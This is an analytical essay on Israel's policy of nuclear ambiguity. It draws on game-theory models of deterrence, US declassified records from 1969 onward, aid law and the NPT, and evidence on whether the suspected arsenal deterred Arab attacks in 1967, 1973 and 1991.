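*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) offers one explanation, using a game between A, a big power known to have advanced weapons, and B, a small power that starts without any. A may be a dove, who does not want to attack, a hawk, who will attack whether or not B is armed, or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if B is unarmed. B is usually "normal" but has a small chance of being "crazy", which means that it benefits more from having the weapons and might do something with them that would hurt A, such as sharing them with terrorists. It does not mean that B is irrational.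 Neither player knows the other's type.

In the simplest version, the players move in this order:

1. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. A sees neither the decision nor the result.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
3. A decides whether to attack.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only its own, and this game has more than one. In the "full disclosure" equilibrium, B always reveals any weapons it has. If B refuses to admit inspectors, A therefore concludes that B is unarmed, and an opportunistic A attacks. This gives B a strong reason to arm itself, so it always starts a programme.

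In the "full ambiguity" equilibrium, B never admits inspectors. If B is unarmed, it refuses because opportunists would attack if they found out. If it is armed, it refuses because A would take a display of weapons as a sign that B was crazy, and might attack to disarm it. A therefore learns nothing from the refusal and has to rely on its prior estimate of the chance that B is armed.

As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose that A would suffer a loss of 100 from attacking an armed B, after allowing for the benefit of destroying the weapons, and that A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is armed. The expected loss is then 40, so A attacks only if it expects to gain more than that. If it would gain 30, it does not attack even when B is unarmed, an effect that Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt". If it would gain 60, it attacks even when B is armed, a mistake it would have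 avoided had it known about the weapons.

This doubt can last only if a normal B sometimes arms itself, because otherwise its silence would frighten too few attackers. But B would have no reason to pay for weapons if A never attacked. When a normal B arms some of the time but not always, the chance of an attack in equilibrium equals the cost of the programme divided by the protection B can expect from it.

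Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that ambiguity can substitute for weapons. Doubt partly protects a small power (B), which then has less reason to build a bomb, so a big power (A) that insists on inspections may end up with more armed neighbours. Whether ambiguity benefits A depends on the cost of a weapons programme. If the programme is so expensive that a normal B would not arm even when it could hide nothing, A gains nothing from ambiguity. If it is very cheap, B will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunist types of A would rather know whether it has. For costs in between, ambiguity makes every type of A better off. The effect on B is less clear, because ambiguity protects it when it is unarmed but makes some attacks more likely when it is armed.

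The big power can bluff too. In another version of the game, A can first send B a message. Some opportunists demand inspections, since they would act on the results. Doves and hawks both send friendly messages, because neither needs the information and both would prefer B to be unarmed. B can't tell whether a friendly message comes from a dove or a hawk. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the message no longer reassures B and the arrangement breaks down.

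### When suspicion invites an attack

An opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's game does not attack if it thinks B is probably armed. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) study a country with the opposite preference, which wants to attack its enemy if the enemy has a bomb but not otherwise. For simplicity, they count a country as having a bomb if it is within a year or two of one, and they assume that an attack is sure to destroy the bomb or the facilities for making it.

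The suspected country moves first, secretly deciding whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can open its facilities to prove it. If it keeps them closed, its enemy consults an intelligence system whose accuracy both sides know before deciding whether to attack. The enemy does not know how much the suspect would lose by opening up. Some suspects would lose only a little pride, while others would lose so much standing at home that they would rather be attacked. This may have been true of Saddam Hussein before 2003.

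If the less proud type of suspect loses little enough by opening its facilities, it opens them, and only the other type remains under suspicion. If it would lose more, both types keep their facilities closed, which is called pooling, and the enemy cannot tell which type it faces or whether that suspect has a bomb. Very good intelligence encourages pooling, because an innocent suspect can then rely on its enemy to find out the truth and has less reason to accept an inspection.

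Jelnov and colleagues' main result is that worse intelligence can lead to more attacks when the suspect wants a bomb badly enough to take a considerable risk for it. Below a certain level of accuracy, the enemy always attacks after a report of a bomb and sometimes attacks after a report of no bomb. Above that level, it never attacks after a report of no bomb and sometimes holds back even after a report of a bomb.

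In one of their examples, the intelligence is right 80% of the time, and 90% of suspected countries are closed, meaning they never open up. If a closed country has no bomb and the intelligence correctly indicates this, the enemy still attacks 37.5% of the time, because it knows that more than half of the closed countries with a clean report do have a bomb. In the example's equilibrium, about 82 of every 100 closed countries have built one, and the intelligence wrongly clears about 16 of them. It correctly clears about 14 of the 18 that have not.

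The 37.5% figure applies only to innocent countries that the intelligence has correctly cleared. About 5% of all suspects in the example are innocent, correctly cleared and attacked anyway. Even so, an innocent suspect would benefit if its enemy had better spies, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might gain by leaking information to those spies.

These models give different reasons for refusing inspections. Baliga and Sjöström's small power wants to avoid an attack, while the proud suspect in the other game wants to avoid humiliation. The sequel, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser 2018), adds a suspect that has no bomb and wants to provoke an attack, because being the victim would win it support at home and abroad.

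The most important difference between the two games is what happens to the weapon in an attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, an armed B always harms the attacker, whereas in Jelnov and colleagues' game, the attack destroys the suspect's bomb before the suspect can use it. Stronger suspicion should therefore deter an attacker who expects retaliation and encourage one who expects to destroy the weapon safely.

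A small change to the threshold calculation shows when stronger suspicion invites a strike and when it discourages one. Suppose the attacker's only aim is to destroy a suspected weapon. It gains 50 if it succeeds, loses 10 if there was nothing to destroy, and loses 1,000 if the weapon survives and the owner uses it. If the attacker thinks an existing weapon has a 1% chance of surviving and being used, the strike is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the weapon exists, is above about 20%, and more evidence of the weapon makes the strike more attractive. If the chance of retaliation is 10%, the strike is never worthwhile, and more evidence makes it less attractive. With these numbers, a chance of retaliation above about 5% rules out the strike at any level of suspicion.

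A suspected programme is therefore in most danger before it has produced a weapon that could survive an attack. Baliga and Sjöström similarly note in their conclusion that a country that has completed only some of the steps towards a weapon may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack. Israel was in this position for most of the 1960s.

Suspicion can also provoke an attack by making the other side afraid of a first strike. Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for the chance of an enemy strike above which striking first makes sense. Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first is worth −100 because the enemy can retaliate only weakly, and being struck first is worth −1,000. The critical risk is then 10%. If the enemy's weapons would survive and make striking first worth −900, it rises to 90%. Ellsberg therefore recommended protecting retaliatory forces, for example by putting missiles on submarines,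 without making them much better at striking first. On this reasoning, Israel's submarines would make a crisis less dangerous if its enemies believe the submarines carry nuclear missiles and would survive an attack.

### Where the games fit Israel badly

Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel as a country whose ambiguity may create a deterrent without inviting sanctions or an arms race. But Israel differs from the small power in their game in several important ways, beginning with the amount of doubt. A country that stays silent in the game may well have no weapons, whereas few people doubt that Israel has them. A bluffer also could not easily produce evidence like Israel's plutonium plant and stock of missiles. The game better describes Israel in the mid-1960s, when even American officials disagreed about whether it had a weapons programme.

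Israel's reason for silence also differs from the one in the game, where the small power hides its weapons because showing them would make it look crazy. Israel's actual concerns are closer to sanctions, an arms race and embarrassing a friendly government, given its private understanding with the United States, and the game's payoffs include none of these. The game also leaves out whether B would be willing to use its weapons. An attack on an armed B always sets them off, which amounts to setting q, the chance of use, at 100%, while for Israel that chance is the more doubtful part of the threat.

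Israel also has more than one possible attacker. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, comes closer to its situation by modelling a country with two adversaries. One is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other to attack pre-emptively if it is developing strong forces, so whatever the country reveals could encourage one of them. Whether silence is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. The model would explain why a country might want to look neither weak nor too strong, but it leaves out an ally like the United States, which supplies arms and would prefer not to have to respond to an announcement.

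Jelnov and colleagues assume that a strike is sure to destroy the bomb. This fits Israel poorly today, because its enemies would have to find and destroy missiles, aircraft and submarines, along with warheads whose locations they may not know. The game fits Israel better as the attacker. Jelnov and colleagues apply it to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, in which Israel and the Western powers try to judge what Iran has built, and they cite Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as an example of a limited strike.

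Both games also include inspections that would settle the matter, which the American visits to Dimona never did. The players in both games share starting odds and know that they do. Israel's enemies, though, may each be almost sure that it has the bomb without being sure what the others believe.

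## Why an open secret works differently from an admission

If outsiders are already 95% sure that Israel has nuclear weapons, an Israeli announcement would barely change an attacker's calculations. Yet Israeli and American leaders have avoided one for more than half a century. Their caution makes sense only if an admission would change something besides the belief that the weapons exist.

### A cat in the building

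Suppose a tenant keeps a cat though her lease bans pets. The landlord has heard it through the door and the neighbours have seen it at the window, but nobody has mentioned it. This is mutual knowledge. Everyone knows about the cat, but not everyone can be sure the others know that they know. The landlord can keep a tenant who pays her rent on time, and the neighbours can suppose he hasn't noticed.

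Then the tenant talks about her cat at a residents' meeting. Everyone in the room already knew about the cat, but now it is common knowledge, which means that everyone also knows that the others know, and so on without end. A neighbour who wants a dog can ask why the rule applies only to him. The landlord can no longer claim ignorance, so he has to enforce the lease or let everyone see that he won't.

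Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people really treat the two situations differently. The group, which included the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the version described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns. The buns were a good bet only if a butcher made hot dogs the same day, and he would do that only if the price was high enough. The baker therefore had to guess what the butcher knew. Participants learned the price in one of four ways:

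- A messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- A messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- A messenger told both, and the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would hear about the butcher's own message.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to both.

About 10% of the bakers made the buns when only they had heard the price, and just under half did so in the two conditions where the messenger told both. More bakers took the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than in any other condition, although they learned nothing more about the price from it. People can behave this way without thinking through an endless series of "he knows that I know", and *Recursive mentalizing and public salience* (2026) proposes that they track only a few layers.

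The bakers wanted to cooperate, whereas many governments would rather leave Israel's arsenal alone. The lack of an announcement gives these governments an excuse to do nothing, as it did for the landlord. It may also make joint action harder for anyone who wants it. The experiments make this plausible but did not test it.

The existence of Israel's arsenal may already be common knowledge. Newspapers around the world print the figure of 90 warheads, and any diplomat can assume that other diplomats have read it. But outsiders cannot assume that the Israeli or American government will treat the arsenal as an official fact. Laws, treaty obligations and public promises often depend on official facts, so an admission could have large consequences even if it surprised nobody.

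### What Kissinger wanted to keep quiet

In 1969 most of the senior American officials who dealt with the Israeli nuclear programme wanted to restrain it. The Pentagon wanted to press Israel hard from the start, while the State Department preferred to begin with persuasion. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned in July that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) includes many of the papers from this debate.

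Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, would also have preferred an Israel without the bomb. But in a paper of 19 July he suggested the smaller aim of stopping Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming "an established international fact". Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, reasoned that Washington could not control the programme, might not want to try, and might already be too late, but could perhaps persuade the Israelis to keep their weapons secret. He thought this would be enough, because the programme would have no international consequences until the public knew about it.

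Kissinger worried most about how the Soviet Union, which armed Egypt and Syria, would respond. He warned that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb could lead Moscow to supply nuclear weapons to Arab countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. The Americans also saw that Moscow might not want to pay for an Arab effort to match Israel. The Soviets might therefore "have an incentive not to know", according to White House papers quoted in Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*.

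Secrecy also made it harder for the United States to pressure Israel. Washington's best leverage was to withhold the Phantom aircraft that Israel had bought the year before, but Israel's supporters in the United States would then demand a reason. The administration would have to release the aircraft or reveal that Israel had, or was close to having, the bomb, as the Nixon Foundation explains in its summary of the paper.

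Kissinger saw two objections to telling the Israelis that secrecy was the American aim. Doing so would make the United States an accomplice and leave a record that would be hard to defend. It would also allow Israel to let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any promise to Washington, which is a fair description of what Israel has done since.

Burr and Cohen found no proof that the paper reached Nixon, who made the final decision largely by himself. He would not use the Phantoms as leverage, and on 26 September he met Golda Meir alone in the Oval Office. No one has found a record of what they agreed. The best evidence is a later memo in which Kissinger recalled Nixon telling Meir that his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and carry out no tests.

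Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged to Nixon, openly or tacitly, that Israel already had a weapons capability. This is informed speculation, but if they are right, it shows how little effect an admission has when it stays private. Nixon could know the truth for certain without having to act on it, because no other government could be sure that he knew.

Within two weeks of the meeting, Rabin gave Kissinger Israel's answer on whether it would promise not to possess nuclear weapons. Israel "will not become a nuclear power", he said. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing the weapons, and Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept it. *Communication and deniability*, a study of how people react to denials, offers a reason why listeners let such answers pass. A speaker can always claim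 to know best what he meant, so a listener may prefer not to argue. Kissinger had another reason to accept the answer, since it gave the administration a "rationale for standing down" in its own files.

In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. Nobody seems to have told lower-level officials about the new policy, and in June one of them was still trying to schedule another visit to Dimona.

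By 1975, US officials explicitly distinguished between what they believed about Israel's nuclear programme and what they were willing to say. That year, a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about the programme. The CIA had already stated its belief that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted to give a much vaguer answer. In a memo published by Cohen and Burr, the officials warned that if a clear answer leaked, it "would have the effect of fact" and cause serious political trouble in the Middle East and among America's allies.

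### Letters that avoid the word

After the 1991 Gulf War, Israeli leaders no longer thought an unwritten understanding was enough. In *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel's Worst-Kept Secret*, a *New Yorker* article of 2018, Entous reported that four presidents, from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump, had signed secret letters on the subject. Clinton's staff drafted the first one as part of an agreement for Israel to join the 1998 Wye River talks with the Palestinians, according to Israel Hayom's *Trump pledges not to pressure Israel on nuclear issue* (2018). In it, Clinton promised that no future American arms-control initiative would weaken Israel's deterrent.

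The letters refer only vaguely to Israel's "deterrent" capabilities (Wilner, 2018, *Trump signed letter declining to press Israel on nuclear question*). According to The Forward's *Revealed*, Israeli leaders see them as a pledge not to press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons while it faces existential threats, whereas American officials say the letters are less explicit than this and not binding. Plainer wording would have settled the disagreement, but a signed letter that mentioned Israel's nuclear weapons would be an American acknowledgement as soon as it leaked.

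### Would a formal finding stop American aid?

American law gives Washington another reason for silence. Two amendments restrict aid to countries that seek nuclear weapons. The Symington Amendment of 1976 covers countries that trade in uranium enrichment equipment without full international inspections, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 covers nuclear explosions and trade in technology for extracting plutonium. Senator Stuart Symington said countries taking steps towards a nuclear option could not expect the United States to "help underwrite that effort", in a speech quoted by IRmep, a campaign group critical of American policy towards Israel. Israel has received more American aid since the Second World War than any other country, $174 billion before adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025).

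Some commentators claim that a formal American finding that Israel has nuclear weapons would automatically end nearly all aid. Others say the aid is already illegal. In a complaint to a federal court, IRmep (2016) argued that every administration since Gerald Ford's had broken both amendments. The Justice Department replied that only the president can decide whether they apply to Israel, according to *Is Foreign Aid Solely Up to the President?* (2016), an article by a critic of the aid. *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?* (2026) points out that no president has ever made the determination the Symington Amendment requires.

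The amendments apply to particular acts, such as trading in certain technology or exploding a device, and not to owning a bomb. Israel arranged to buy its plutonium plant from France in 1957, about twenty years before Congress passed either amendment. A president could therefore say that Israel has nuclear weapons and still decline to find that it had done anything the law forbids, so the cutoff would not be automatic. The clearest trigger would be a new nuclear test.

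Even so, an admission would leave the president with less discretion. The law includes a waiver, which IRmep reproduces, but to use it the president must certify "reliable assurances" that the country will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. No president could honestly certify this about a country that had just announced an arsenal. Some campaigners go further. In a letter published by Peace and Planet News, they say that the president cannot waive the Glenn sanctions at all after a nuclear explosion, and that Congress would have to pass a new law.

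Congress has supported aid to Israel for decades and would probably pass an exemption if one were needed. But its members would have to vote openly for an exception to their own rules on nuclear weapons, and other countries could ask for the same treatment. Congress can avoid that vote as long as Israel's nuclear weapons remain officially unacknowledged.

### Egypt's restraint

Egypt was the Arab country best placed to build a bomb in response to Israel's, but it never did. Evron, in his article for E-International Relations, attributes this partly to Israel's silence. Arab leaders almost certainly know about the arsenal, he argues, but without an Israeli declaration they can tolerate it and face less pressure at home to match it. In *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*, Freedman recalls making a similar argument in the 1970s. He predicted that if Israel openly declared its bomb, Arab governments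 would be forced to show they could build one too. They would ask the Soviet Union for help, which it would be reluctant to give, while Washington would come under pressure to stop arming Israel.

The best evidence for this view comes from the Arab League. According to Evron, the League decided at its March 2009 summit that its members would leave the NPT if Israel declared its nuclear capability. Few of those governments can have doubted by then that Israel had the bomb, so they were tying their response to the declaration rather than the weapons. Evron adds that Egyptian delegates have said much the same in private at international conferences. Still, it is easy to threaten to leave a treaty in circumstances that may never arise. Egypt was also campaigning for Israel to disarm, and had good reason to discourage Israel from claiming the status of an open nuclear power.

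Egypt's history makes silence look less important. Its president Gamal Abdel Nasser pursued nuclear weapons in the 1960s mainly to balance Israel, as Mark Fitzpatrick, a British-based non-proliferation expert, writes for the Stimson Center. Israel was then hiding its programme as well as it could. Egypt did not start again later, when the secret became much harder to ignore. In 1974 Israel's president, Ephraim Katzir, spoke publicly of the country's "nuclear potential", and Egypt proposed at the United Nations that the Middle East be free of nuclear weapons. Vanunu's photographs in 1986 did not lead to an Egyptian bomb either. These episodes would have given an Egyptian government eager for a bomb enough justification to build one, though Israel's defenders can answer that its official silence survived both.

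Egypt had other reasons for restraint. It could not count on Soviet help, and a weapons programme would have been expensive for a poor country that had lost much of its air force in 1967. It made peace with Israel in 1979, recovered the Sinai peninsula and began receiving large amounts of American aid. Building a bomb would have endangered all of these gains. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981. Evron himself says that Egypt decided against nuclear weapons after a rational calculation.

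These reasons probably explain most of Egypt's restraint, and Israel's silence made that restraint easier to defend within Egypt. Silence had less effect on other states. Fitzpatrick thinks the wish to balance Israel was also a prime motive for Libya's and Syria's nuclear efforts, and the political scientist Zeev Maoz argues that Israel's arsenal encouraged its neighbours to arm.

### The other members of the treaty

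Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Israel could not join as a nuclear power even if it announced its arsenal. An announcement would force the treaty's members to choose between punishing Israel, demanding that it disarm, and accepting an openly nuclear state outside their rules. Each choice would be awkward for members that trade with Israel or depend on the United States. While Israel says nothing, they can keep inviting it to join as a non-nuclear state, as though it might have no weapons.

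Washington has helped keep this possible. Cohen and Burr write that after 1969 the United States gave Israel some political cover at the treaty's review conferences. Washington had its own reputation to protect, since the State Department had warned Nixon that most of the world would blame the United States if Israel became known as a nuclear power.

Evron cites India and Pakistan to show that treaty members react more strongly to open weapons than to suspected ones. Most governments knew or suspected that both countries had small arsenals before the two tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In his view, the tests still changed how others saw them and did considerable damage to the treaty's authority. The United States imposed sanctions on both. The comparison supports his point but overstates the effect of an announcement alone, because India and Pakistan also proved that their bombs worked,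 and each was publicly reacting to a rival. An Israeli statement without a test would be less dramatic, though governments would still have to decide what to say about it.

Israel still faces criticism despite its silence. Arab states have used treaty meetings for decades to demand a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, and Fitzpatrick calls Israel's arsenal the main motive for that demand. But a general call for a weapon-free zone doesn't oblige any government to penalise Israel by a certain date.

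### Why nobody forces the question

Israel's opacity has depended on other governments deciding that they were better off not exposing it. The United States could have ended it at any time with one official sentence, and the Soviet Union could have made it very difficult to maintain by publishing its own intelligence and demanding a response.

Even governments hostile to Israel could have reasons to leave its arsenal unacknowledged. Moscow broke off relations with Israel in 1967 and armed its enemies, but the Americans thought Moscow might prefer not to know about the arsenal, since knowing could oblige it to protect its Arab allies against a nuclear power. Egypt wanted to avoid an arms race that it would struggle to afford. Washington wanted to keep arming Israel without giving up its opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons, and in June 2026 the secretary of state still declined to confirm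 the arsenal when a congressman asked about it.

Opacity therefore requires that the parties able to force the issue gain more by not raising it. Iran and American campaigners against aid would both like Israel's arsenal to be treated as an official fact, but neither can speak for a government whose statement would settle the matter. Opacity would be less stable if a more powerful government changed its mind. For example, if Egypt wanted its own bomb, it would have good reason to publicize Israel's as much as possible.

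## Whether the suspected arsenal has deterred attacks

Successful deterrence leaves historians very little evidence. If an Egyptian general planned to march on Tel Aviv but gave up the idea for fear of a nuclear bomb, the only record of his decision may be a paper in a closed archive.

Israel's enemies have also had other reasons to hold back. Israel's army and air force have repeatedly beaten those of its neighbours, the United States has kept Israel's forces well supplied, and Egypt and Jordan have made peace. Fitzpatrick, writing for the Stimson Center, thinks Israel is so superior in conventional forces that it doesn't need to make nuclear threats. That superiority could explain why no Arab army has invaded since 1973.

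Attacks that happened are better documented than attacks that did not, but they are easy to misread. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, so the arsenal had failed to deter missiles, but it might still have deterred poison gas. For each attack, it helps to ask what the attacker believed about Israel's weapons, what it could have done but didn't, and why. The best evidence comes from the attacker's side. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, repeats the maxim that "all deterrence is self-deterrence". Of the leaders who attacked Israel, only Saddam Hussein has had a large part of his private records fall into foreign hands.

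### 1967: a bomb too new to deter

Egypt had known about Dimona since the end of 1960, and in 1966 President Nasser threatened a preventive war if Israel tried to build nuclear weapons. The crisis of May 1967, however, began when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai peninsula, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

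Dimona made the 1967 crisis worse but probably did not cause it. Egyptian reconnaissance aircraft flew over the area twice in May, and Israeli commanders feared that bombers would follow. But if Nasser had mainly wanted to destroy the reactor before Israel had a bomb, a surprise raid would have made far more sense than closing the Strait of Tiran, which gave Israel two weeks to prepare for war.

There is no good evidence that fear of an Israeli bomb restrained Nasser either. Egypt did not strike first, but Washington and Moscow had both urged it not to. Israel's technicians were still assembling their first devices, and Egypt could not have known they were so close. Israel was therefore still at the stage when suspicion is more likely to invite an attack than to deter one, as in Jelnov and colleagues' game.

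### 1973: why Egypt and Syria stopped where they did

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which they believed had nuclear weapons, so doubt about whether the arsenal existed cannot explain the attack. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already said publicly that Israel had nuclear weapons, and had claimed that Egypt's biological weapons were an effective deterrent against them. These details come from *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a study for CNA, a research centre that works for the American government.

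Within about a day of attacking, Egypt had some 850 tanks and 90,000 men across the Suez Canal, and by midday on 7 October the Syrians held more than half of the Golan Heights and stood a few kilometres above Israeli towns in Galilee. But both countries had planned a limited war. Egypt wanted to seize and hold a strip of Sinai, recover the prestige it had lost in 1967 and force Israel and the United States to negotiate. Syria wanted the Golan back, and its troops had orders not to cross the Jordan River without further permission. According to the memoirs of General Gamasy, a senior Egyptian commander, Egypt also intended to use only conventional weapons.

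Sadat himself reportedly attributed these limits to Israel's nuclear capability. Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister in 1977, told Cohen that Sadat said to him that year that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". The remark is suggestive, but it is second-hand and was made four years after the war, when Sadat was trying to make peace with Israel and had reason to stress how modest his aims had been.

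Scholars disagree about how much the bomb mattered to the planners. Shlomo Aronson, an Israeli historian, argued that the Arab governments may have feared that a nuclear threat protected Israel's pre-1967 borders, and that Israeli leaders might panic if the fighting reached their towns. Evron studied Egyptian military documents captured by Israel and concluded that Sadat did not take the nuclear issue into account. Sadat never expected to get further than the mountain passes 30 to 40 kilometres east of the canal.

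Air defence explains that expectation well. Egypt had built one of the world's densest networks of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles along the canal, and troops who advanced beyond its range would be exposed to the Israeli air force. Freedman, in *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*, finds this an easier explanation of Egyptian caution than rumours of nuclear missiles, and the fighting supports him. When Egyptian tanks pushed east on 14 October to relieve the pressure on Syria, they left most of their missile cover behind, and Egypt lost more than 200 tanks in a day.

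Geography helps to separate the two explanations. Egypt's missile cover ended a short way east of the canal, while the old Israeli border was about 200 kilometres away across the desert. An army that feared only a nuclear response to an invasion of Israel could have advanced much further than the Egyptians planned to. Colby and colleagues think Sadat probably judged that Israel would use nuclear weapons only if an invader threatened its existence, so he paid little attention to those weapons when planning a war for Sinai. In terms of the earlier threshold formula, he thought the chance of use was close to zero for that war. The arsenal may have deterred a bigger war, but Egypt was too weak to fight one anyway.

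The Syrian front is a harder test because the Golan is close to Israel proper. On the afternoon of 7 October, the Syrians stopped advancing with daylight left and little opposition ahead. Martin van Creveld, a military historian, speculated that Israel might have dropped a nuclear hint in Damascus. Colby and colleagues list more ordinary reasons, including heavy casualties, fuel shortages, fear of attacks on the flanks, and a habit of waiting for the next wave of troops as the plan required. Without the Syrian archives, nobody can rule out a hint, but the available evidence can be explained without one.

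### The alleged nuclear alert

Many accounts of the 1973 war say that Israel armed its nuclear weapons and let others know. *Time* magazine reported in 1976 that Israel had assembled 13 bombs in 78 hours. In his 1991 book, Hersh added that Israel did so partly to blackmail the United States into sending arms, and partly to warn Egypt and Syria, through Soviet intelligence, not to cross the pre-1967 borders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Yom Kippur War* (2022) still states as established fact that the prime minister ordered a high alert.

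Colby and colleagues spent almost a year checking the story. They searched open and classified American archives, interviewed officials from both countries and held a workshop with participants and experts. They found no document that recorded an Israeli alert, and almost none of the American officials they asked remembered one. The exception was William Quandt, who handled the Middle East for the National Security Council. He recalled an intelligence report, from between 7 and 9 October, that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed this was a nuclear step because the missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with conventional explosives.

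James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, would almost certainly have been entitled to see such a report but did not remember it. Colby and colleagues still believe Quandt, because he had the right access, has told the same story for more than 20 years and has nothing obvious to gain from it. They conclude that Israel probably readied or checked its missiles, as any army might during a surprise attack, and that it did not mean this as a signal to anyone.

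Colby and colleagues reject the story that Israel used nuclear blackmail to get American arms. Quandt said the report set off no "alarm bells" in Washington, and the American arms airlift began in earnest only on 13 October. Kissinger does write of blackmail in his memoirs, but Colby and colleagues think he meant a proposal that Golda Meir fly to Washington during the war to plead for weapons, a plea Nixon would have found very awkward to refuse.

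Israeli leaders did come close to discussing a nuclear explosion. On 7 October Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, badly shaken by a visit to the northern front, asked Meir to let the head of the atomic energy commission come in and talk about "demonstration options". Dayan wanted permission to prepare, so that Israel could carry out a demonstration within minutes if it later decided on one. Two other ministers objected at once and Meir refused. This account comes from Azarayahu Arnan, an aide who was waiting outside the room and heard what had happened from his minister. *When Israel Stepped Back from the Brink* (Cohen 2013) describes the better-known version, in which Dayan persuaded the cabinet to arm the weapons, as mythology based on anonymous sources and circumstantial evidence.

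An article from an Israeli research institute, *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, goes further and denies that Israel manipulated its nuclear forces in any way. It also says that anyone doing so without top-level approval would have been very unlikely, whereas Colby and colleagues think Dayan may have acted on his own.

The dispute has limited relevance to deterrence because Egypt and Syria probably could not detect a change in the readiness of Israel's missiles. An alert could hardly have frightened them unless the Soviet Union told them about it. If nuclear weapons influenced them at all, it was through what they believed before the war.

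### 1991: Iraq's missiles and Saddam's tapes

In January and February 1991, while an American-led coalition was driving Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israel, by Golov's count. All of them carried conventional explosives, although Saddam had threatened to use weapons of mass destruction. Iraq hoped that Israel would hit back and that the Arab members would then leave the coalition. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent against an enemy who is trying to provoke it, and the danger for Saddam was a response far more severe than the one he wanted.

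Many Israelis and Americans have credited nuclear deterrence with keeping Iraq from using chemical warheads. Researchers can test that belief against records that American forces captured in Iraq in 2003. Golov counts more than 800 of them, including audio and video tapes. The Wilson Center's *New NPIHP Documents Show Iraqi Responses to US Deterrence Signaling* announced the release of 26 fully translated documents on how Iraq responded to American threats.

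The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, a summary of a 2010 discussion, reports how David Palkki, a researcher at the archive that held the records, tested three common explanations of Iraq's restraint:

- **Fear of American nuclear retaliation.** James Baker, the secretary of state, gave Iraq a warning in early January that many people understood as nuclear. But Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq did not use chemical ones, and he had made preparations for it, including rehearsals for evacuating parts of Baghdad.
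- **Fear that the coalition would overthrow him.** Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to do this anyway.
- **Technical problems.** In January 1991 the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use, and the missile attacks showed that Iraq could reach Israeli cities.

In the first two cases the weak point was assurance, since Saddam expected to be punished anyway. Palkki still thought deterrence had succeeded for a variety of reasons, and that these three explanations together could not fully account for the outcome.

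Golov is more sceptical, concluding that American and Israeli deterrence had some effect but was not the main reason for Iraq's restraint. Saddam believed he could hit Israel with unconventional weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. In one recording, asked about fitting chemical warheads to some of the missiles, he agreed "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity", according to a translation quoted by Middle East Transparent. The coalition then stopped fighting without marching on Baghdad, so the greatest emergency he might have had in mind did not happen.

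Saving chemical weapons for a last resort is consistent with being deterred, since a state might do so for fear that using them earlier would bring disaster. But it is hard to attribute Iraq's restraint to Israel's bomb in particular. Iraq also fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and fought coalition troops in Kuwait without using chemical weapons, and Israel had not promised to protect either. An explanation of Iraq's restraint toward Israel, Saudi Arabia and the coalition has to rely more on the United States, or on Saddam's own plans.

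*Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* claims that Israel's policy of nuclear opacity has deterred non-conventional attacks. Iraqi records give this claim limited support at most, even though 1991 is the best-documented case of an enemy having such weapons ready and not firing them.

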